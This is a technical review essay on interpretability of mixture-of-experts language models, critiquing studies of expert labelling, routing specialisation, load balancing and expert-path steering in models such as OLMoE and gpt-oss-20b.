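The comparison with OLMo-7B makes it unlikely that total parameter count explains the result. But OLMoE has about 1,049,000 feed-forward neurons and OLMo-7B has about 352,000, so OLMoE had three times as many chances of containing one that matches a concept well. The dense and mixture-of-experts models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained to compare the two designs would be a better pair.

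Even without these problems, the probes would show only that some neurons detect a concept very well. Finding one such neuron for each of 58 concepts provides little evidence about the other million neurons in OLMoE. It also doesn't show that the selected neurons respond to nothing else, since a neuron that detects digits could also respond to something that was rare among the comparison tokens.

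### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then reason that an expert as a whole must have a recognisable task if most of its neurons stand for single concepts and the router sends it a coherent family of inputs. The probes do not test whether the inputs are coherent. That assumption comes from earlier work on routing, and Lasy and colleagues dispute it.

To find out what an expert does, the researchers ran two million tokens of varied text through the model in passages of 32 tokens. They ranked the passages by the expert's largest contribution to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, its router weight times the length of its output vector. They gave a language model 20 of the top 40 passages, along with the words the expert promoted most according to the logit lens, and asked for a one-sentence description of the expert. They then asked the same language model to judge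 which of 20 new passages matched the description. Ten were other top passages, and ten were passages on which different experts in the layer were active.

They did this for about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8, and the scores for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

A description can score 0.8 even if it matches five of the ten passages from other experts, as long as it matches all ten of the expert's own, because its precision is then 0.67 and its recall is 1. A description can also score highly if it lists several concepts. One ERNIE expert's description covers numerical sequences and school-related phrases, and another's covers algebraic variables and Japanese honorifics. A language model could apply either description accurately.

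The larger problem is that the labels describe only the passages where an expert's output is strongest. An average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, or 250,000 in this sample, while its top 40 passages contain at most 1,280 tokens. One expert in layer 14 has a label about the rules of role-playing games, and it promotes words like "dungeon" after contexts such as "go into". Role-playing games are unlikely to make up an eighth of the text, so most of this expert's tokens probably come from other text, unless the router selects it unusually rarely. The label would still be fair if the expert's output on those other tokens were close to zero, but checking this would require measuring its contributions on all its tokens.

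### The trigger-and-target test

To test whether labelled experts affect what the model writes, Herbst and colleagues chose ten experts at random in each of three OLMoE layers. A language model wrote 20 test cases for each expert using only its label, and the researchers checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word that the expert should run on and a target word that it should make more likely. One case for the role-playing expert is a sentence about a blue elixir that restores 50 points of something, and the target is "mana".

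They then used direct logit attribution to estimate how much a component directly adds to the target's score. This method is essentially the logit lens applied to one word, with an approximate correction for the final rescaling. In most cases, the chosen expert ranked first or at least among the top eight of the 64 experts in its layer. In 80% of the cases written for other experts in the layer, the router did not select the chosen expert.

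The top-eight result adds little to the finding that the expert ran. OLMoE selects only eight experts and the other 56 contribute zero, so any selected expert that promotes the target at all is automatically in the top eight. The 80% figure is also weak evidence, because the router leaves out an average expert on 87.5% of tokens regardless of topic. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently selected these experts on cases written from their labels alone. This shows that the labels correctly predict some situations in which an expert runs, but it doesn't show how many others there are.

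Herbst and colleagues say that the test captures the model's causal mechanics, but they did not remove any expert. Attribution measures only what an expert adds directly, so it misses whether other experts duplicate that contribution and how the expert affects later layers. These indirect effects are especially likely for experts in layer 4, which is followed by 11 more layers. Masking the 30 experts on the same 600 cases would be a simple extension.

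### Fine-grained tasks

Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that an expert usually performs a narrow task, which may fall within a subject without covering all of it. Their best example is an expert in OLMoE's last layer that closes LaTeX brackets. It is active in mathematical notation, especially on single-letter variables, and promotes closing braces. Its label had a perfect F1 score. Other experts complete chemical suffixes or continue a phrase after "and".

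They also looked for specialisation without relying on a language model's descriptions. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar words and recorded how the tokens that each expert receives, and the words it promotes, are distributed over the clusters. If $P$ is an expert's distribution, $Q$ the average for its layer and $M$ the midpoint between them, the expert's score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

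$$S = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The score is 0 if the expert matches the average and 1 if the two share no clusters. The table gives the scores of three experts with 10 and with 5,000 clusters.

| Label of the expert | Tokens received: 10 clusters | 5,000 clusters | Words promoted: 10 clusters | 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
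| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives nearly the same mixture of tokens as the whole layer but promotes a much narrower set of words. An expert can therefore look specialised by its output but not by its input. The clusters ignore context, so the letter "C" counts the same in a formula as in someone's initials, and the low input scores do not prove that the bracket expert handles unrelated subjects.

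In the late layers, the scores for promoted words are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts have narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But part of the difference comes from the measure itself. If half of a layer's promoted words are about bees and half about wasps, an expert that promotes only bee words scores 0.31, but it scores 0 if the two clusters are merged. Merging can never raise the score, so finer clusters would generally give higher scores for a broad expert too. It is also doubtful that the ten clusters correspond to subjects such as biology, since the paper's only example at that level is a cluster of word stems like "analys" and "synth".

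The individual examples are better evidence than the averages. An expert that closes brackets does not fit the idea that experts specialize in fields like medicine and law.

### Scoring the same labels another way

Lasy and colleagues applied this labelling method to OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b but tested the descriptions differently. For each expert, they used 15 passages in which the router sent it at least one token and 85 in which the router sent it none. The descriptions' average F1 score was 0.305 for OLMoE and 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b. On OLMoE, a list of the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert scored higher, at 0.342. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

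These scores are much lower than 0.8, but F1 depends heavily on the share of positive examples. If this share is $\pi$, someone who always answers "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With ten positive and ten negative passages, $\pi$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. With 15 positive and 85 negative passages, the score is 0.26. The descriptions of OLMoE's experts therefore did only slightly better than no description. A score of 0.8 in the original test has to be compared with 0.67.

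We can also calculate what a score of 0.8 on balanced passages would become if 15% of the passages were positive and the judge's error rates stayed the same.

| Own passages matched | Other passages wrongly matched | F1, balanced | F1, 15% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Any combination of error rates that gives 0.8 on balanced passages gives at least 0.41 in the new test. The change in balance could explain much of the drop, but probably not all of it on OLMoE, the only model that both teams labelled.

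Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the tests make a direct comparison unfair. Their positive passages include any token the router sends to the expert, even if the expert contributes almost nothing, whereas Herbst and colleagues used only passages with the strongest contributions. They also used different language models, and told the judge to be conservative and to reject mere overlap in words or subject. The 15% is roughly the share of *tokens* that an expert receives. A passage of a few dozen tokens will usually contain at least one of them, so 15% doesn't match the natural share of passages either.

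Some descriptions could pass the stricter test. Those that Lasy and colleagues built from SAE features reached 0.602 on OLMoE, though they could list many separate uses of an expert. Labels based on an expert's strongest outputs thus seem to describe those outputs fairly well but miss much of what the router sends to the expert. Neither test is ideal for predicting the side effects of a mask. A better test would draw tokens at random from everything the expert processes, weight each by the size of the expert's contribution, and measure how much of the total the label covers.

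## Does the router send each expert one concept?

Lasy and colleagues also studied the router's choices directly, and compared two hypotheses about what the tokens sent to an expert have in common.

Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, the text an expert receives comes from similar micro-domains. If an expert receives text about anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, "medicine" is a fair label for it. Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, an expert receives text from micro-domains that have little to do with each other. One expert that Lasy and colleagues examined responds both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to spices and herbs.

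The hypotheses disagree only if there are more micro-domains than experts. If a layer had 64 experts and text consisted of 64 micro-domains, each expert could handle one and would be coherent under either hypothesis. With fewer micro-domains, some experts would share one or stay idle. But with 6,400 micro-domains, each sent to eight experts, an average expert would handle 800, and the hypotheses differ on whether those 800 are alike. Lasy and colleagues argue that they usually aren't, because of interference and load balancing.

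### Interference inside an expert

Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Diodes and bruises almost never occur in the same token, but anatomy and disease often do, as in "pneumonia". Training therefore favors sending anatomy and disease to different experts and grouping each with unrelated features.

This leaves out the benefits of keeping related inputs together. The fact that pneumonia affects the lungs is useful for inputs about both anatomy and disease, and if those inputs went to different experts, both experts might have to store it. Separate experts also don't prevent all interference, since their outputs are added to the same residual stream. If interference were the main influence on routing, features that lead to the same expert should occur together less often than features that lead to different experts. Lasy and colleagues do not report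 this comparison.

### Load balancing

The argument from load balancing has better experimental support. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write the usual penalty as

$$L = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average softmax weight. Suppose a layer has four experts, one each for code, law, medicine and sport, and sends each token to the right one with a weight close to 1. On a batch with equal amounts of all four subjects, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the penalty is 1, the same as for a perfectly even spread. On a batch of nothing but code, one expert receives everything and the penalty is 4. The same router looks perfectly balanced or completely unbalanced, depending on which tokens the calculation covers.

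Most open-source training software calculates the penalty within a micro-batch, the small portion of text that one processor handles at a time. A micro-batch often contains only a few sequences, which may all be about the same subject. The penalty then pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts.

Qiu and colleagues trained models that differed only in how much text the penalty was calculated over. No expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics when the penalty covered only a micro-batch, but many experts processed over 20% of the mathematics tokens when it covered the whole batch. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code.

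The models also predicted text better. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, increasing the number of sequences from 4 to 512 lowered the perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038. To check whether this came from the variety of the text or just the amount, the researchers calculated the load over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. The perplexity was 8.041, so the improvement came from the variety. They report only performance for this check, not how specialised the experts became.

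The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly reports that experts in a 16-billion-parameter model specialised more by subject when training did not require each sequence to use the experts evenly. *EMO* (2026) restricts all the tokens of a document to a shared pool of experts, which encourages groups of experts to specialise without any subject labels. A lack of subject experts is therefore partly a result of training choices that developers can change.

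It is unclear how much of this applies to the two models Lasy and colleagues studied. OLMoE's training batches contained about 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument applies to OLMoE only if its developers calculated the penalty over smaller portions of each batch. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss.

Even when every subject is spread over all the experts, each expert can still handle related tokens. Commas, verbs and closing brackets occur in nearly every document, so an expert for one of them could receive a steady share of the tokens from each sequence. Balancing within small batches discourages an expert on medicine, but it still allows experts on grammar or punctuation.

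Balancing over large batches still conflicts with single-concept routing because, as Muennighoff and colleagues suspected, some concepts occur far more often than others. In OLMoE, perfectly balanced experts would each process 12.5% of the tokens. If chess made up 0.01% of the text, an expert that handled only chess would receive less than a thousandth of its share and would have to process other tokens to make up the rest. A concept that made up 30% of the text would need at least three experts. An expert can therefore be both balanced and monosemantic only if its concept has the right frequency. Real models have some leeway, since training penalises imbalance but doesn't forbid it. Monet has more because its training balances the half-experts, which still lets the complete experts differ in how often they run.

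This rules out a balanced expert for chess alone, but such an expert could still cover a coherent domain, because the router could fill the rest of its quota with tokens about other games and sports.

### Counting clusters

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used SAE features as stand-ins for micro-domains and looked for the features that lead the router to choose each expert. They started from the expert's routing margin,

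$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's router score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if its margin is positive. In the small layer used earlier, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, expert 1 has a margin of 2 and expert 3 has a margin of −1. The contribution of feature $f$ to the margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i,$$

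the feature's activation times the rate at which the margin grows along its direction. For each feature, the researchers took the average positive contribution on tokens that the expert processed and subtracted the average on tokens that it did not. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept the 20 best for each.

A language model then described every feature from the passages where it was most active. An embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and the k-means algorithm grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

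Features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. This figure comes from the formula

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6,$$

which assumes that all 50 clusters are the same size. The results are about two thirds of the way from one cluster to the random value. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts keep some thematic coherence while still covering many unrelated micro-domains.

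The gap below 16.6 may not be real, because k-means clusters usually differ in size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 80% of the features, random selection would give about 11.9 clusters, close to what Lasy and colleagues observed. Shuffling the selected features among the experts and counting again would give a better baseline. If the gap is real, it counts against interference as the main influence on routing, because a router that kept related features apart would spread each expert's features over more clusters than chance.

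The distance from 1 is also hard to interpret. An expert with two features in each of ten clusters has a count of 10. An expert with ten features in one cluster and each of the other ten in its own cluster has a count of 11, although it has a clear main theme. The count doesn't reflect how many of the expert's tokens each feature accounts for, or how similar the clusters are. A domain as broad as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters.

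Some of the spread may come from the method. A feature for chemical names might help select four experts, but the method assigns it to only one, so the others can lose part of a theme they share. The clusters are also based on descriptions of what activates a feature. An expert that closes brackets, like the one Herbst and colleagues found in OLMoE, might have features for formulas, code and legal citations, and would look scattered even though it does the same job in each. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that routing might group tokens by the processing they need, and leave this for future work.

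The numbers depend on the SAE and on the clustering. With five clusters instead of 50, even 20 random features would span at most five, while much finer clusters would push the count towards 20 for nearly any expert. Each result also comes from one layer of one model. I trust the conclusion that a typical expert is not devoted to one narrow topic, because 11 clusters is far more than one. The measure is too crude to show how unrelated an expert's micro-domains are.

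### Experts with a preference

Lasy and colleagues also tested whether experts specialise in particular sources of text. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, through gpt-oss-20b and divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means the source makes up the same share of the expert's tokens as of all tokens. If an expert with an average load processed every token from GitHub, its ratio for GitHub would be 8.

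A few experts strongly preferred one source, such as GitHub or ArXiv, but most ratios were close to 1. This is good evidence against the idea that each expert handles one source. It is weaker evidence about domains that cut across sources, as Lasy and colleagues point out, since medical text, for example, appears on the web as well as in journals.

Other models seem to sort inputs more by meaning. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's routing follows meaning more closely than earlier models' routing does. However, DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer and the comparison model has eight, so two inputs are less likely to share experts by chance in DeepSeek-R1.

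The results of Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, are also consistent with a partial preference. They fed six models nine kinds of text, including code, medicine and Chinese, and picked the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each kind. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, and different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected for random sets.

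These neurons were spread unevenly over many experts. In OLMoE, about 17% of the experts held 72% of the neurons that were important for just one kind of text. The router sent those experts a share of that kind of text 13.5 percentage points larger than their share of the others. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts serve several domains but favour some. This fits the evidence better than the view that each expert serves a single domain or an arbitrary mixture, but the study's nine kinds of text are too broad to show whether an expert combines unrelated topics within one of them.

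### Describing an expert as a list

If an expert handles many micro-domains, a good description should list them. Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, takes the 45 features that contribute most to each expert's routing margin. For each feature, it collects passages in which the feature is active, some where the expert runs and some where it does not. A language model compares the two groups, merges features that follow the same pattern, and writes one description of when the router selects the expert.

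A second language model then used the description to predict which new passages contained tokens sent to the expert. 15% of the passages contained such tokens, as in the stricter label test described earlier. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Prediction based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
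| RouterInterp's description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written from ordinary passages sent to the expert, without SAE features, scored 0.42. They matched 81% of the passages that were sent to the expert, but only 30% of their matches were correct. One version of RouterInterp matched 64% of these passages, and 47% of its matches were correct.

RouterInterp describes one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b as responding to words for bruises and other injuries, technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. "Technical and structured writing" covers code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms, so it could fit a lot of text.

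The scores show that a list of features helps predict routing, but not that the features are unrelated. An expert that handles only medicine would also need many features, such as those for organs, drugs and symptoms. The same applies to Lasy and colleagues' finding that a classifier predicts routing better when it can use more of the SAE features active on each token. They could separate the two hypotheses by restricting each description to its largest coherent theme and measuring how much the score falls.

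RouterInterp also depends on the quality of the SAE. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that used SAE features had an F1 score of 0.73 when predicting which experts would process a token, compared with 0.59 for one that used the most active entries of the residual stream. In layer 16, where the SAE's reconstructions were worst, the SAE classifier scored 0.44 and the other scored 0.56. Some routing that seems impossible to describe may seem that way only because the SAE lost the relevant information.

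The language model that judged the descriptions was about as reliable as a person. On 150 examples, it agreed with human judges 86% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Similar vectors go to similar experts

Lasy and colleagues tried to describe what each expert receives. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, studied why tokens go to the same experts at all. The router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so it can't give two nearly identical vectors very different scores. For tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$, they prove that

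$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x'\rVert \le \lVert W_r\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(x-x')\rVert + \lVert W_r(I-\Pi)(x-x')\rVert.$$

The left side is the distance between the tokens' router scores. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the directions along which the tokens in a sample vary most, and $\lVert W_r\Pi\rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a vector in those directions. The last term covers the other directions and is usually small. The proof writes the difference between the vectors as the sum of a part in the directions $\Pi$ keeps and a part in the others, then applies the triangle inequality.

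Similar vectors get similar scores, and usually the same experts, except near the threshold. If the router stretches vectors by a factor of at most 2, the scores of two vectors that are 0.1 apart differ by at most about 0.2. In the layer with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this is too little to change which experts run, but it could be enough if the second and third scores were 1.0 and 0.9.

Tokens with similar router scores don't necessarily have similar vectors. The router in gpt-oss-20b reads at most 32 of a vector's 2,880 dimensions, so two tokens can differ greatly in the others and still get the same scores. Wang and colleagues describe similarity between vectors as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. Their measurements on five models support only that it is sufficient, because tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores.

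This helps to explain how an expert can serve unrelated micro-domains. If we replace the token's vector with its SAE reconstruction, the expert's score becomes a sum over features,

$$s_i \approx \sum_f z_f\,(w_i \cdot d_f) + \text{constant},$$

where $w_i$ is the expert's row of the router matrix. If $w_i$ points partly along the direction for bruises and partly along the one for diodes, either feature can select the expert. But the bound also limits how far the router can separate related micro-domains to avoid interference. If the vectors for anatomy and disease are very similar, the router needs large weights to tell them apart.

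The bound holds for any linear router, including a random one, so it isn't evidence for either hypothesis. Whether an expert receives vectors from a coherent domain depends on how the model arranges those vectors and which directions the router projects them onto.

### Why small batches hide the subject

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for Qiu and colleagues' results. Suppose each token's vector is $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to every token in the batch and the $\xi_i$ are individual differences that average to zero. If the router scores are small, the softmax is approximately linear, so the differences cancel and an expert's average weight over the batch is

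$$\bar p_e \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\left((W_r\mu)_e - \text{mean}(W_r\mu)\right).$$

If the shared part $\mu$ adds 0.4 to the score of one of four experts and nothing to the others, that expert's average weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. Balancing the load requires $\mu$ to add the same amount to every expert's score, so $\mu$ no longer affects the selection.

In a batch of only code, the signal that marks text as code is part of $\mu$, and load balancing pushes the router to ignore it. The same may happen to the signal that marks text as law in a batch of only legal text. In a mixed batch, these signals differ between tokens, so the router can use them without unbalancing the load.

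The calculation assumes small scores and considers only load balancing, so Wang and colleagues expect real routers to weaken shared directions but not ignore them entirely. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models trained without a balancing penalty. Those two models also used a different training algorithm, so the missing penalty may not explain the difference. In at least one of them, the tokens' vectors did not become more alike in later layers, so its router had less of a shared direction to weaken.

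### Routing that resists explanation

Wang and colleagues' more sceptical conclusion comes from cases where knowing the subject doesn't help much in predicting which experts are used. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions through three mixtures of experts. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. They then compared pairs of sets by dividing the number of experts they shared by the number in either.

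The routing of solutions overlapped by about 60% when different models answered the same question, and also when the same model answered different questions. The overlap was much higher when the same model answered the same question twice. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected the routing about as much as which question it answered.

Two sets of 20 experts that share 15 have an overlap of 60%, so that figure is not low in itself. In a layer with 32 equally used experts, a set would need 26 of them to cover 80% of use, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 68%. Real use is less even, so the random value would be lower, but we can't judge the 60% without knowing that value. All the questions were about mathematics, so we can't tell from the experiment whether mathematics has its own experts. A solution's wording, layout and length could change the mixture of micro-domains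 even if every expert were coherent.

The experts a model uses while reading a prompt are also a poor guide to the ones it uses while replying. Ling-mini used nearly the same experts to read pairs of different requests. Once it began to write, the experts stayed similar for some pairs but differed sharply for others.

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-20b, which used nearly the same experts in its late layers for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on replies. They suspect that the late layers were already preparing the reply, which gpt-oss tends to begin with similar words whatever the subject. ERNIE-4.5, a non-reasoning model, showed no comparable effect.

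Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the model's internal vectors. Lasy and colleagues are more optimistic because SAEs offer a way to describe those vectors, and the descriptions predict some of the routing. But they tested the descriptions on existing text from the Pile, not on the model's own replies. Routing can change when the model starts to write, so a description that works on existing text might not identify the right expert to mask during a reply.

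## Is the path through several layers a better unit than the expert?

Ye and colleagues agree with Lasy and colleagues that the router sends unrelated inputs to the same expert. They argue that an expert path is still monosemantic because each layer narrows down what the token can be.

A path through several layers can be more specific than a single expert only if the layers group tokens differently, so that unrelated inputs sharing an expert in one layer are separated in another. Ye and colleagues therefore began by examining what the router in each layer responds to, in six models including OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

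### What the router can and cannot read

Each router score is the dot product of the token's vector $x$ with one row of the router's matrix $W_r$. It therefore depends only on the part of $x$ that lies in the row space, the set of all vectors that we can build by adding multiples of the rows. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this space, the projection $P = VV^\top$ splits the vector into two perpendicular parts:

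$$x = \underbrace{Px}_{\text{readable}} + \underbrace{(I-P)x}_{\text{unreadable}}.$$

Projecting a row onto the row space leaves it unchanged, so $W_rP = W_r$ and

$$W_r(I-P)x = W_rx - W_rPx = 0.$$

The unreadable part adds nothing to any score, so it can't affect which experts run in this layer. Ye and colleagues get $V$ from the singular value decomposition of $W_r$, a standard calculation that needs no training or tuning.

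Suppose the vector has two entries and the router has one row for each of two experts, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Both rows lie on the same line, so only one of the two dimensions is readable. The vector (5, 0) splits into a readable part, (1.8, 2.4), and an unreadable part, (3.2, −2.4), and the scores are 3 and −3. If we reverse the unreadable part, the vector becomes (−1.4, 4.8), but the scores stay the same. The same expert runs, but its output can be very different because it receives the whole vector.

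In real models, the readable part is small. It has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and only 32 in gpt-oss-20b.

### What the probes found

Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's highest-scoring expert from each part of its vector. The table gives the approximate accuracy.

| Probe's input | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable part | 99% | 35% |
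| Unreadable part | 67% | 65–75% |

They conclude that each layer's experts turn unreadable content into the signal the next router reads, and that this signal changes from layer to layer.

The 99% only confirms that the split works, since the readable part determines all the router's scores. The unreadable part can't influence the choice of expert in its own layer, yet it predicts that choice (the 67%) about as well as it predicts the choice in the next layer. Predicting the next layer's choice well therefore doesn't show that the unreadable part causes it.

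The comparison is also uneven, because the unreadable part of a gpt-oss vector has about 90 times as many dimensions as the readable part. Probes on 32 randomly chosen directions would show how much of the gap comes from the number of dimensions alone, but Ye and colleagues do not report such a test. And 35% is far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing at random among 32 experts, so their description of it as "almost no information" is too strong.

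The same problem affects the finding that the readable part changes much more between adjacent layers than the unreadable part, whose cosine similarity is 0.75–0.90. If two routers each read 32 random directions out of 2,880, the readable parts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 even if the token's vector did not change. The finding may therefore mean only that successive routers read different directions. That is still enough for the argument about paths, which requires only that the layers sort tokens differently.

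The probes also located a token's language, identity and position mainly in the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. These features were more readable in the first and last layers. This fits the masking results of Chen and colleagues, who found that masking a language's experts disrupted that language in early or late layers but hardly affected it in the middle ones. Here too, though, the unreadable part has an advantage because it is larger.

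### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues illustrated what paths distinguish by plotting the routes of 500 colon tokens through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in type annotations, before lists and in clock times followed visibly different groups of routes.

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found that the three uses of the colon had different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined. A single layer is therefore usually enough to tell these uses apart, so the example does not show that we need a path. The surrounding text differs too, because type annotations occur in code and clock times mostly don't. Colons with different roles within Python, such as those in dictionaries and slices, would be a harder test.

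The main evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's highest-scoring expert in each layer from 8 to 16. They then grouped the tokens that had the same expert in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They report that thousands of groups were similarly coherent.

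### Would any partition this fine look pure?

Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{13}$ paths, about 3.5 million for every token in the sample. Adding a layer to a path can split the group of tokens that share it but can never merge two groups. Long enough paths will therefore look monosemantic regardless of what the experts do, because each group will contain only a single token or a few near-copies.

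In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the highest-scoring experts for 7.18 million tokens in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts. They found 6.26 million different paths, so at least 74% of the tokens were alone on their path. Nine-layer paths are shorter, so more tokens will share them, but Ye and colleagues do not report how many. Five thousand groups of 20 tokens, for example, would cover only 1% of their sample.

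They compared the readable part of the vector with the unreadable part and with the whole vector. In each layer, they used k-means to sort the tokens into 32 clusters, separately for each of the three. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers, and examined 100 groups of each kind.

| Tokens clustered by | Groups rated interpretable | Distinct tokens in a sample of ten |
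|---|---|---|
| Readable part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Whole vector | at least 95% | 1.4 |
| Unreadable part | at least 95% | 1.1 |

All three methods allow the same number of combinations, and all three produced interpretable groups, so interpretability can't be evidence for paths in particular. Even a partition of the unreadable part, which doesn't influence routing in its own layer, produced interpretable groups.

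In the last column, groups based on the unreadable part mostly repeated one token, while groups based on the readable part combined different tokens with a common meaning. Finer grouping alone doesn't explain this, since splitting groups further would normally make them less varied. So the readable part seems to discard some of a word's form and keep something more abstract.

It is less clear that training gave the routers this property. Any projection onto 32 dimensions discards a lot of detail, possibly including what separates "overseas" from its Chinese translations. Repeating the analysis with random matrices in place of the routers would test this. The count of 4.3 may also include variants such as a word with and without a capital letter. The comparison used k-means clusters, so it tested the readable part of the vector and not the paths themselves.

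The random control is especially important because any linear router tends to send similar vectors to the same experts, as Wang and colleagues showed, and this would happen in layer after layer. A path would then roughly encode where the token's vector lies, and its meaning would come from the vector. A commenter on the LessWrong post *research log monet peer sparse experts* had a similar first impression of single experts, which seemed to specialise only in things that k-means on the residual stream would also find, but on a closer look found that they picked out more abstract functions.

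Including all the selected experts in the path, not just the top one, would make the partition much finer still. gpt-oss-20b has about $10^{41}$ possible sequences of four-expert sets over nine layers, and hardly any two tokens would share one. But Athmaram and colleagues found that the highest-scoring expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B normally has a weight of about 0.42, so a path of top experts describes less than half of the blend.

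### Forcing tokens onto a path

Ye and colleagues suggest steering a model by changing the readable part of its vectors, but they did not test this or mask any path. Athmaram and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B-A3B along paths by changing the router scores instead, which leaves the input to each expert in the edited layer unchanged. For a given concept, they found the expert that most often ranked first in each layer across a few example tokens. They then added 8 to that expert's score in every steered layer while the model generated text. The router filled the other seven places as usual.

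One experiment routed colons from type annotations along the path for clock times. The prompts were lines of code ending in a colon, and the table shows the share of digits in the continuation.

| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| All, along a random path | 0.02 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

The path clearly changed the text, but the model wrote strings such as "188108824081" rather than clock times, so "digits" may describe the path's effect better than "time". Steering only the beginning of the text worked fairly well, probably because digits make more digits likely.

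Paths for topics had much less effect on the text. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and steered 60 neutral English prompts along it. The probability of English religious words was 7.1 times as high as with a random path, but still only 0.8%. A money path raised the probability of money words 3.6-fold, but the model didn't write them any more often. Only three of the nine topics responded, religion and money strongly and law weakly. The nature path made nature words less likely and religious words more likely. Tokens about a topic can therefore share experts that do little to make the model write about it.

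The intervention was also very strong, since the added 8 raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96 and nearly reduced the layer to a single expert. When the religion experts got a weight closer to normal, religious words were still about 3.5 times as likely as without steering, though the result on a second list of words was not statistically significant. The effect depended on which experts the path contained. Random experts given this lower weight had no such effect, and random experts chosen to match the religion experts in how often they run, or in the size of their outputs, did not reproduce the effect of full steering.

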